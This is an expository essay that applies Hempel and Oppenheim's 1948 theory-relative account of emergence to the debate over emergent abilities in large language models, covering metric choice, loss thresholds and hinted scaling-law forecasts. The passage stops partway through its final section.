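# Hempel and Oppenheim's Theory-Relative Emergence and the Emergent Abilities of Language Models

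## What Hempel and Oppenheim meant by emergence

In philosophy, an emergent property is a property of a whole that supposedly does not follow from anything people know about its parts. The stock example is the liquidity of water, since hydrogen and oxygen are both gases at room temperature. AI researchers use the word for abilities that large language models have and smaller ones lack. This raises the question of whether the emergence of an ability is a fact about the model or about what people could predict. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim dealt with the general form of this question in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). They held that a property is emergent only relative to a theory, a choice of parts and a choice of facts about those parts, a notion best called theory-relative emergence.

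A language model is an artificial neural network that learns to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Given "To be or not to", it might give the highest probability to "be", as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, example by example, to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training, and is a common measure of a model's scale. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. One example in the *International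 AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) is MMLU, which consists of undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law. A scaling law is a regular relationship between scale and performance. In practice, researchers fit a formula to smaller models and use it to predict the loss or score of larger ones.

"Emergence" has two meanings in this field. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes an older use in which every ability of a neural network is emergent, because engineers design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. In the newer use, an emergent ability is one that arises suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Most of the research literature equates emergence with this abrupt appearance, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence*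 (2025). But whether an ability is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it, from what information and with what theory.

### The view they attacked

The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, and the word to G. H. Lewes, who contrasted "emergent" with "resultant". C. Lloyd Morgan illustrated the contrast in 1923, in *Lecture I. Emergence*, with carbon bisulphide. Its weight is a resultant because one could have calculated it before the first molecule formed, by adding the weights of the carbon and sulphur. Several of its other properties are emergents, which on this view nobody could have predicted without observing the compound.

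C. D. Broad made the view more exact in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). For Broad, the characteristic behaviour of a whole made of components A, B and C in some relation R is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other forms. A clock's behaviour is not emergent in this sense, because someone who has never seen a clock, but who knows how its springs and wheels fit together and has learnt mechanics from other things, can predict exactly what it will do.

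Silver chloride seemed to pass Broad's test for emergence. Studying silver alone and chlorine alone would not reveal its chemical properties. Studying other compounds would not help either, because chemistry had, so far as Broad knew, no general law for deriving a compound's properties from those of its elements. A chemist had to examine samples of silver chloride itself. Broad still thought its properties were fully determined, since silver and chlorine always yield them when combined in the right proportions and relations.

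Samuel Alexander advised scientists to accept such a property with "natural piety", as something that admits no explanation. Morgan repeated the advice, and Hempel and Oppenheim credit the phrase to him. The logical empiricists, the movement of scientifically minded philosophers to which Hempel belonged, disliked this advice. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, argue that philosophical criticism ended British emergentism, although its end is usually attributed to the rise of quantum mechanics. Critics at the time complained that Broad had no good reason to treat mechanics and chemistry differently. If chemists must watch reactions to learn the laws of chemistry, they argued, physicists must also watch colliding bodies to learn the laws of motion.

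### Explanation as deduction

Hempel was the principal proponent of the "covering law" theory of explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*. On this theory, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and particular facts.

The first example in the 1948 article is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly, then rises. The particular facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws describe how much glass and mercury expand when heated, and how poorly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room, so the column drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass, and the column rises. Anyone who knows the facts and the laws can deduce both the drop and the rise.

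Hempel and Oppenheim write the facts as C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ, the laws as L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ, and the description of the event as E. They set four conditions. E must follow logically from the Cs and Ls. The laws must be necessary for the deduction. The premises must be testable by experiment or observation, and they must be true.

Prediction has the same form as explanation. An explanation supplies the premises after E has happened, while a prediction derives E from them beforehand. An explanation is therefore fully adequate only if its premises, considered in time, would have allowed someone to predict E. By this demanding standard, saying that a car turned over because a tyre blew out is at best a fragment of an explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

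Some accounts of what language models can do are fragments of the same sort. Millière and Buckner note that once a model has an ability, researchers can often trace it back to the training data. A model's plausible chess moves are not very mysterious if its data contain thousands of chess games. But nobody could have derived the skill from the data beforehand without a law about how much of which data yields which skill.

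Because explanation and prediction share a form, a property is both unexplainable and unpredictable from the parts if it cannot be deduced from them. The article considers only laws that hold without exception and sets aside statistical laws because they raise special problems.

### Parts, facts and laws

In Part II, Hempel and Oppenheim try to apply this test to the emergentists' usual claims and find that the claims leave out too much information. Some of the ideas came from their friend Kurt Grelling, who had discussed emergence with them by letter. Grelling and his wife both died during the war, victims of Nazi terror.

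The volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. Whether the wall's volume follows from the volumes of its parts therefore depends on what counts as a part. For this reason, Hempel and Oppenheim ask for an explicit part relation, Pt, such as "constituent brick of", "molecule contained in" or, for organisms, "cell of". A "whole" is then simply any object to which other objects stand in that relation.

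The definition must also specify which facts about the parts count. Grelling pointed out that if a property of a whole were emergent only when it did not follow from all the properties of the parts, nothing would be emergent. For example, one property of hydrogen is that it forms a liquid, transparent compound when suitably combined with oxygen. Anyone who knew all the properties of hydrogen would know this one too, and could infer from it that water is liquid.

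Broad had seen the difficulty in 1925. If the "properties" of silver include how it reacts with chlorine, nobody can know all of them until someone has combined the two. If they include only what silver does when it is not reacting, a chemist may know all of them and still not know the law that governs the compound. Broad thought the two usages were equivalent in practice. Hempel and Oppenheim instead require a claim of emergence to name an attribute class, G, which lists the kinds of facts about the parts that a prediction may use. G must also be non-trivial, meaning that it may not contain attributes that logically entail that the parts form a whole with the property in question.

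Within that limit, whether a characteristic counts as emergent depends on the choice of G. For example, knowing the electromotive force (the voltage that drives a current) of each battery in a system is not enough to predict the force of the whole system. Two equal batteries give twice the force of one in series, but only the force of one in parallel, so G also has to include how the batteries are connected.

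Whether something is emergent also depends on which laws the available theory contains. When a piece of copper and a piece of zinc are partly immersed in sulphuric acid and joined by a wire, a current flows. Even a full description of the copper, the zinc, the acid and their arrangement isn't enough to deduce the current unless the theory includes laws about how batteries work, or broader principles of physical chemistry. Paul Henle had already tied emergence to the theories accepted at a given time in 1942, but he didn't mention parts.

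### The definition at work

The full definition has five terms. The occurrence of a characteristic W in an object w is emergent relative to a theory T, a part relation Pt and an attribute class G if no deduction by means of T leads to that occurrence from a complete description of the Pt-parts of w with respect to the attributes in G. "Complete" here means that the description states, for every attribute in G, which of the parts have it. With D for the description, the condition is

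T, D ⊬ W(w)

where the crossed-out turnstile means that what stands on the right is not deducible from what stands on the left. A characteristic as such is emergent, relative to the same three things, if its occurrence in any object is.

The article's worked example is sarco-lactic acid, a form of lactic acid found in muscle. A solution of it rotates the plane of polarised light, which is light whose waves all vibrate in one plane. Chemists call this optical activity. Let w be a solution of the acid, W its optical activity, and Pt the relation "atom in an acid molecule of". Let G contain the kinds of atoms and how they are bonded to one another. The description D then includes the fact that one carbon atom in each molecule is asymmetric, meaning that it is bonded to four different atoms or groups: a hydrogen atom, a hydroxyl group, a methyl group and a carboxyl group.

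Suppose first that T covers chemical bonding but contains nothing about how molecular structure affects polarised light. A chemist can find the asymmetric carbon atom in D but cannot derive W, because no premise connects the atom with light. The optical activity is therefore emergent relative to this T. Suppose next that T also includes the law that one asymmetric carbon atom in a molecule implies optical activity of the solution. W now follows from D and this law in a single step. Relative to the enlarged theory, the optical activity is not emergent, though nothing about the acid has changed. A law of this kind, which links facts about parts to a property of the whole, is a micro-macro law.

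The law alone is not enough, however. If G is limited to the chemical characteristics of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen and leaves out the arrangement of the atoms, D no longer includes the presence of an asymmetric carbon atom. The law then cannot be used to deduce the optical activity, which is emergent again.

The law is also too simple. Ordinary synthetic lactic acid has the same asymmetric carbon atom, but it is an equal mixture of left-handed and right-handed molecules whose rotations cancel, so its solution is optically inactive. A careful chemist would add handedness to G and amend the law to match. The deduction in the example is still valid, but explaining a property requires true premises as well as a valid deduction.

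Predicting weight also requires a law, although Morgan and others held weight up as the obvious case of a property that anyone can predict by addition. Nobody can derive the weight of a water molecule from the weights of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom without a statement of how the molecule's weight depends on theirs. The rule that the weights simply add up is an empirical generalisation, and relativistic physics has shown that it is not strictly correct. Relative to a theory without any such rule, the weight of a molecule is as emergent as its optical activity.

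Broad would have agreed with much of this. In his example, two taps each fill a tank at a known rate, and it does not follow logically that both together fill it at the sum of the two rates. They may share a pipe, or one may run hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes on mixing. People overlook the law of composition only because it is so familiar. Broad differs from Hempel and Oppenheim over cases where no general law of composition is known. He took seriously the possibility that no such law existed and that the law for silver chloride was ultimate. On the 1948 definition, the lack of a general law is a feature of the theory T that chemists happen to have.

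Hempel and Oppenheim also answer the emergentist objection that a phenomenon is absolutely emergent if nobody could have discovered the relevant laws before it first appeared, even though they may be easy to find afterward. They give two examples of successful prediction. Dmitri Mendeleev noticed that the characteristics of the known chemical elements recur in a periodic pattern. In 1871 he used the pattern to predict an undiscovered element, and correctly described various properties of it and of several of its compounds. Chemists discovered the element, germanium, in 1886. Similarly, physicists predicted the explosion of the atomic bomb and its enormous release of energy from principles established beforehand.

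Mendeleev's forecast is awkward for Broad in particular because it rested on what chemists knew about other elements and their compounds, which is exactly the evidence Broad had thought useless for making predictions like this. One success is enough to refute the general claim that new properties cannot be foreseen before they first appear, even though it does not prove that chemists could have foreseen every property of every compound.

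Under this definition, a phenomenon can also count as emergent merely because T lacks the terms used to describe it. For example, on the 1948 reading, the claim that life is emergent means roughly that present physics and chemistry cannot explain certain biological phenomena from data about the atoms and molecules in organisms. But descriptions of those phenomena use biological terms that physics and chemistry lack, so nobody can deduce them from physics and chemistry alone. To make the claim worth discussing, Hempel and Oppenheim add to T all the known laws that connect the physical and chemical level with the biological one. The same precaution makes sense for language models. A scaling law that predicts only the loss contains no term for arithmetic, so it is trivially true that nobody can deduce from it how well a model will add. The claim that this ability is emergent becomes interesting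 when T also includes whatever researchers know about how loss and addition are related.

### Relative, but not subjective

Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that emergence reflects the scope of our knowledge at a given time and is "not an ontological trait inherent in some phenomena". A phenomenon that is emergent relative to today's theories may not be emergent relative to later ones. They also worry that the idea of absolute unpredictability encourages scientists to give up looking for the laws that would predict such phenomena.

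David Miller, in *Comments on "Studies in the Logic of Explanation"* (1948), commended the article but thought it was mistaken about how emergents relate to prediction. In their *Reply to David L. Miller's Comments* (1948), Hempel and Oppenheim object that Miller uses "emergent" interchangeably with "unpredictable", and treats both as properties that an event could have by itself. In their example, an astronomer can predict a lunar eclipse from the positions and speeds of the celestial bodies at some moment, together with the laws of celestial mechanics and some principles of optics, but not from the laws alone. The eclipse is therefore predictable on one basis and unpredictable on another. Calling it "unpredictable" without naming a basis is incomplete, they write, in the same way as "Straight line l is parallel", which doesn't say what the line is parallel to.

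The comparison with parallel lines also shows that emergence can be relative without being a matter of taste. Whether l is parallel to a second line m is a matter of fact, even though "parallel" makes no sense of l alone. Similarly, people choose T, Pt and G, and may choose them well or badly, but whether W can then be deduced is a question of logic. The answer doesn't depend on whether anyone is surprised by W, and Hempel and Oppenheim distinguish theoretical from psychological novelty at the outset. Failing to find a deduction doesn't settle the question either, since there may be one that everyone has missed.

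Whether something is emergent "at a given time" depends on the time only because T is the theory people hold then. The optical activity of sarco-lactic acid will always be emergent relative to a chemistry without the law about asymmetric carbon atoms, even though chemists stopped using that chemistry long ago. Similarly, if someone calls a language model's ability emergent relative to a stated scaling law and stated facts about the model, others can check the claim and may find it false.

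## Stating exactly what is said to be emergent: the Wei and Schaeffer papers

The best-known claim that language models have emergent abilities comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these abilities seem to emerge only because of how researchers score the answers.

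To judge this dispute by Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, the reader first has to specify the property W, the theory T, the part relation Pt and the attribute class G, because neither paper uses these terms.

### Two claims in one definition

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples from earlier work. Many of them use few-shot prompting, in which a researcher puts a few solved examples before a new question and the model continues the text without further training. One benchmark tests addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumps at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network). In Google's LaMDA models, the score jumps at about 10²³ FLOPs.

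A second example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gets half the answers right, and the largest GPT-3 model did no better when given one solved example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that change. It was trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3.

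The definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. It doesn't follow that the ability is unpredictable. Someone who saves 500 euros a month cannot afford a 10,000-euro car for the first 19 months and can afford it in the 20th, yet anyone could have worked out the month in advance.

It follows only that if all the smaller models score near zero, anyone who predicts a larger model's score by extending the line of their scores will get near zero again and miss the jump. Extending the line is a theory T, though a weak one. The Word in Context episode is good evidence that GPT-3's developers had no better theory in 2020, but much weaker evidence that no better theory was possible.

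### Filling in the blanks

"Can do arithmetic" is too vague to serve as W, because success depends on how the researcher poses the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. In Wei and colleagues' examples, four- and five-digit addition appears in GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs with ordinary few-shot prompting. Training LaMDA models to write out intermediate steps begins to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, some 3,500 times less. A usable W therefore specifies the task, the prompt, any extra training and the scoring rule, such as "scores at least 20% on three-digit addition, given two solved examples, by exact match", where exact match requires every token of an answer to be right.

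Compute is also an incomplete description of a model. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beats chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models trained with more compute do not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, and say that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed. A claim of emergence based only on compute may therefore fail once G includes facts about the data.

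The part relation is the hardest element to specify, because Wei and colleagues name no parts. They predict from smaller models, and a small GPT-3 model is not part of a large one the way a carbon atom is part of a molecule. Their approach is closer to Paul Henle's 1942 definition, which Hempel and Oppenheim discuss in a footnote. According to their summary, Henle calls a phenomenon emergent if people cannot predict it using the theories accepted at the time and the data available before it occurs. For Wei and colleagues, the data are the scores of smaller models, and the accepted theories include scaling laws.

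Henle also required that a prediction follow from the simplest hypothesis that the data and theories allow. This is close to Wei and colleagues' "simply extrapolating", since the simplest hypothesis about a row of near-zero scores is arguably that the next score will be near zero too. Hempel and Oppenheim objected that nobody had a satisfactory definition of simplicity. The objection matters here because another quite simple hypothesis predicts a steep rise from the same flat beginning.

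### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

That second hypothesis is the core of the argument in Schaeffer and colleagues. Suppose that a model's cross-entropy loss per token, a continuous measure of how little probability it gives to the correct text, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The probability of getting a single token right is then p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has n tokens and errors on different tokens are independent, then

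exact match ≈ pⁿ

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ n(1 − p)

For a five-token answer, the two scores look like this:

| Probability that each token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Moving from the first row to the second removes one wrong token and raises exact match by about 7 percentage points. Moving from the second to the third removes one more and raises it by 25. Small tests exaggerate the contrast. On a test of 100 questions, a model in the first row has more than a one-in-three chance of getting every answer wrong, so it can easily seem to lack the ability.

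*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves in general that a jump in a score with a threshold does not imply a jump in the underlying quantity. It also gives a formula for how much all-or-nothing scoring delays visible success as scale increases. If the error on each part of an answer falls as scale to the power −β, a model needs about k^(1/β) times the scale to reach the same score on a k-part answer as on a one-part answer. For example, if the error halves with every fourfold increase in scale, β is 0.5 and a five-part answer requires about 25 times the scale.

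### Three tests of the argument

In their first test, Schaeffer and colleagues had four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with scale. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On this measure the models improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance by exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as the formula pⁿ implies.

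The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues used a statistic that compares the total change in performance with the typical change from one model size to the next, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, though Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the benchmark often scores the same task by several metrics. They also rescored LaMDA with a different metric on tasks where it showed jumps under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared.

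For the third test, they deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Another set classified handwritten characters. Its performance improved steadily on single images but seemed to jump when the score required several correct classifications in a row.

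This last test proves that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose this way. In the paper's limitations section, Schaeffer and his colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

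### Changing the property or adding a law

In Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 terms, the mirage argument makes two different moves. One is to rescore the answers, which changes W, the property said to be emergent, from getting whole answers right to getting few tokens wrong. A smooth curve for the new property doesn't let anyone predict when the old one will appear, just as a rule for a molecule's weight doesn't help a chemist predict its optical activity.

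The table shows that the same average number of wrong tokens can produce very different exact-match scores. Suppose a model gets an average of one token wrong per five-token answer. Exact match is zero if every answer contains exactly one mistake, but 80% if a fifth of the answers are wrong in every token and the rest are perfect.

The formula p⁵ keeps the original W and adds a law to T, as the chemist did with the law about asymmetric carbon atoms. It even allows a proper part relation, in which the whole is the model's answer, Pt is "token of", and G contains each token's probability of being right. The formula then derives the probability that the whole answer is right from facts about its parts, so it is a micro-macro law.

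This calculation assumes that errors are independent. That is an empirical assumption, like the one behind Broad's rule for the two taps, even though the calculation looks like pure arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not independent. When a model adds numbers, for instance, one failure to carry can make several digits wrong.

Even with a correct formula, we would still need to forecast p, and a scaling law for the loss on general text doesn't provide that forecast by itself. The GPT-3 tests used existing models, and they show that the curve is smooth in retrospect. A forecast of the largest model's score from the smaller models' scores would show that the original W is predictable, but the tests did not include such a forecast.

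### Replies and complications

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the argument in 2022. They measured cross-entropy loss on six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, and found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were close to random. But they could not use this smooth improvement to predict the scale at which the scores would jump. They added that scoring long answers by exact match cannot explain every case, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option.

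For such tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. This score sums the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the target value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better, and the score changes continuously with the probabilities.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds that remain after this change. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 English and Chinese datasets. Performance on eight datasets improved from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four, which consist of examination questions and mathematical word problems, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually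 improved. For the two examination datasets, Du and colleagues also measured performance by the Brier score and by the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained.

The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though it has learnt no more about the questions than the first, which has learnt nothing. Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth LaMDA curves in the mirage paper reflect the same effect, with only the largest model beating random guessing, but this depends on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalised the scores.

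Their results are strong evidence that changing the metric does not remove every threshold, but they do not show that the threshold is unpredictable in every sense. Once researchers know that it lies at a loss of 2.2, they can use the loss to predict when another model trained on the same data will rise above chance. The ability is emergent relative to a theory that lacks this fact. The number doesn't transfer to models with different training data or a different way of dividing text into tokens, because their losses are not directly comparable.

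Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), again including Miranda and Koyejo, found another problem with the claim that continuous metrics make performance predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, they studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the correct answer. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the available options' probabilities added up to one, the share fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but using accuracy reduced the correlations further.

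The cause was the probability that models place on the wrong options. Suppose that a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it divides the rest equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Predicting the score therefore requires facts about each wrong option as well as the right one. Similarly, predicting the force of a set of batteries requires knowing how they are connected. In Hempel and Oppenheim's terms, G was too small because it left out the facts about the wrong options, and no smooth metric can make up for that.

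The difficulty of the questions may be another missing fact. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that, as models grow, performance on hard questions falls and then rises, while performance on easy questions rises, falls and then improves steadily. At first the two trends cancel out, so the average stays flat. The average rises sharply when performance on the easy questions starts improving again, and someone who had recorded only the average would have had no warning of this.

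### Where the dispute stands

These researchers now have little reason to disagree about whether a metric can produce an apparent jump. Wei and colleagues allowed for this in 2022, and the mirage paper did not rule out genuine cases. The remaining disagreement is about how much the metric explains. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that scaling laws make overall loss predictable before training, but that abrupt transitions prevent this kind of extrapolation for individual capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

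The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends changing the metric, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and looking for internal changes that precede the jump. A claim of emergence is stronger if it survives these checks.

GPT-3's arithmetic, the first of Wei and colleagues' two examples, is emergent relative to a theory that only extrapolates exact-match scores. It would stop being emergent relative to a theory that could predict the accuracy of each token and how the errors combine. The formula for long answers is little help with the second example, Word in Context, because that task has only two possible answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also could not rescore PaLM's answers, because Google had not made the model available to outside researchers. It is also uncertain how sharp PaLM's jump on this task is, because it lies between two models whose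 training compute differs by about a factor of ten.

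## Testing whether a better theory predicts the ability

If an ability is emergent only relative to a theory, it should stop counting as emergent when someone finds a theory that predicts it. This happened to the optical activity of sarco-lactic acid when chemists added a single law. For language models, most candidate theories are formulas fitted to scores, and a flexible enough formula will fit almost any set of scores after the fact. A good fit to known results is therefore weak evidence, and the theory needs a test that it could fail.

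### What a fair test needs

Mendeleev described germanium 15 years before anyone had a sample of it, so he could not have adjusted his description to match. A fair test puts the forecaster in the same position. Before looking at the result, the forecaster settles the theory, including the shape of the formula, and the permitted data, including the list of smaller models. Someone who tries ten formulas and reports only the closest has shown very little. The target score must also not be used in the fitting.

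No formula will predict a score exactly, so the forecaster has to state beforehand how large an error counts as failure. A forecast of 23% for a model that scores 26% succeeds if the tolerance is three points but fails if it is one. The test also needs a simpler forecast for comparison, because a forecast can be accurate with hardly any theory behind it. For example, if every model in a series scores about 1%, predicting 1% for the next one may well be accurate.

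### A worked case: hinted scaling laws

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent test that meets most of these conditions. The goal was to predict accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematical word problems, for the largest model in the Delphi series. Delphi is a set of open models that share one training recipe and differ in training compute, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Without help, every model below 10²² FLOPs gets between 0.5% and 2% of the answers right, while the largest gets 25.9%. Wei and colleagues call this pattern emergent.

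The standard method is to fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to accuracy as a function of compute. The flat bottom of the S looks much the same whether the curve is about to rise or will stay flat for another thousandfold increase in compute, so many different curves fit the small models about equally well but give very different predictions for the large one. In the Qwen2.5 family, a sigmoid fitted to the two smallest models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, gave a forecast of nearly 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 12%.

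Van Adrichem and colleagues obtain a trend from the small models by giving them hints. One kind of hint puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and another supplies the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden. The third, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. Both models assign a number, called a logit, to each possible next token. The researchers multiply the teacher's logits by the hint level H, add them to the logits of the model under test, and draw the next token from the result. When H is zero, the model gets no help, as in the original benchmark.

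Hints make differences between weak models visible. With half the words of the solution hidden, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scores above 7%. Accuracy also rises smoothly both with the hint level and with compute, which suggests a single law for the two together:

accuracy(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here C is the logarithm of training compute to base 10, F is a floor on accuracy, and A and B are the upper and lower ends of the S-curve. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ determine how much a tenfold increase in compute and one unit of hint contribute. Because the law adds these contributions, hints can substitute for compute at a fixed rate. If one unit of hint is worth a hundredfold increase in compute, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs and given 1.5 units of hint should score the same as an unaided model trained with 10²³. The researchers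 estimate the six constants from the small models at every hint level, then set H to zero and C to 23 to get the forecast.

A forecast made with logit mixing from only models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs came within 3 percentage points of the 10²³-FLOP model's actual score of 25.9%. A standard law fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs to that fit reduced the error only to 12 points. On GSM8K, AIME and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, the median error across Delphi and several families of models trained further after pretraining was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

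### Which blanks changed

The joint law is a new theory T, but the permitted data changed too. The new forecast uses hinted scores and worked solutions, and logit mixing also uses a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was given the solution. The ability is therefore not emergent, to within 3 points, relative to the joint law and this larger set of data. It could still be emergent relative to every theory that uses only the small models' unaided scores.

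Making the test easier with hints improves the forecast only if the hinted scores add new facts about the models. Suppose a hint reveals the correct answer with probability H. A model with unaided accuracy a then scores H + (1 − H)a. Every model with zero accuracy therefore scores H, so the hinted scores don't show which of these models is closer to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove more generally that if a hinted score depends only on the hint level and the unaided score, the best forecast with hints is no better than the best forecast without them. In Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 terms, hints that improve the forecast enlarge G, at least if G may include facts about smaller models as well as facts about parts.

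Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure did not solve the problem either. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried a two-step forecast, first from compute to the model's loss on the worked solutions, then from that loss to accuracy. When they fitted both steps to the small Delphi models alone, the forecast was close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. The loss was informative, but they still had to estimate the link between loss and accuracy from near-zero accuracies. Adding stronger models from outside the series fixed the second step, but developers at the frontier may have no stronger models to add.

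### Held-out scores and advance forecasts

The largest Delphi model already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues did their work, so leaving its score out of the fit gave them a held-out test rather than a forecast made before training. They chose the formula after studying how accuracy behaved across the whole series, including the largest model. That model's score may therefore have influenced their choice of formula, even though they didn't use it to fit the six constants.

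Some forecasts have been made in advance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 already emphasised predictable scaling as an engineering goal, meaning the use of smaller runs to forecast training statistics and benchmark results. More recently, the Marin project, which develops its models in public, registered a forecast of the same large Delphi model's final loss before the run. The forecast was right to within 0.2% and used 300 times less compute than the run, according to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Marin later trained a model with 129 billion parameters whose loss was within 1% of the registered prediction, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026).

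The project has since tried this on a still larger scale. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), published about two weeks into the run, announced a public prediction of the model's final score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources. Pretraining finished on 5 November, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026).

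But these are all forecasts of how well a model predicts text. The Delphi model card also describes a method for forecasting GSM8K accuracy, but mentions pre-registration only for the loss. The best advance forecasts are therefore of loss, which nobody called emergent, and the best forecast of the jump in GSM8K accuracy is a held-out one. A good loss forecast doesn't guarantee a good accuracy forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the largest Delphi model sits near the steepest part of the curve from loss to accuracy, where a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy.

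### Where the laws fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret, or jumped.

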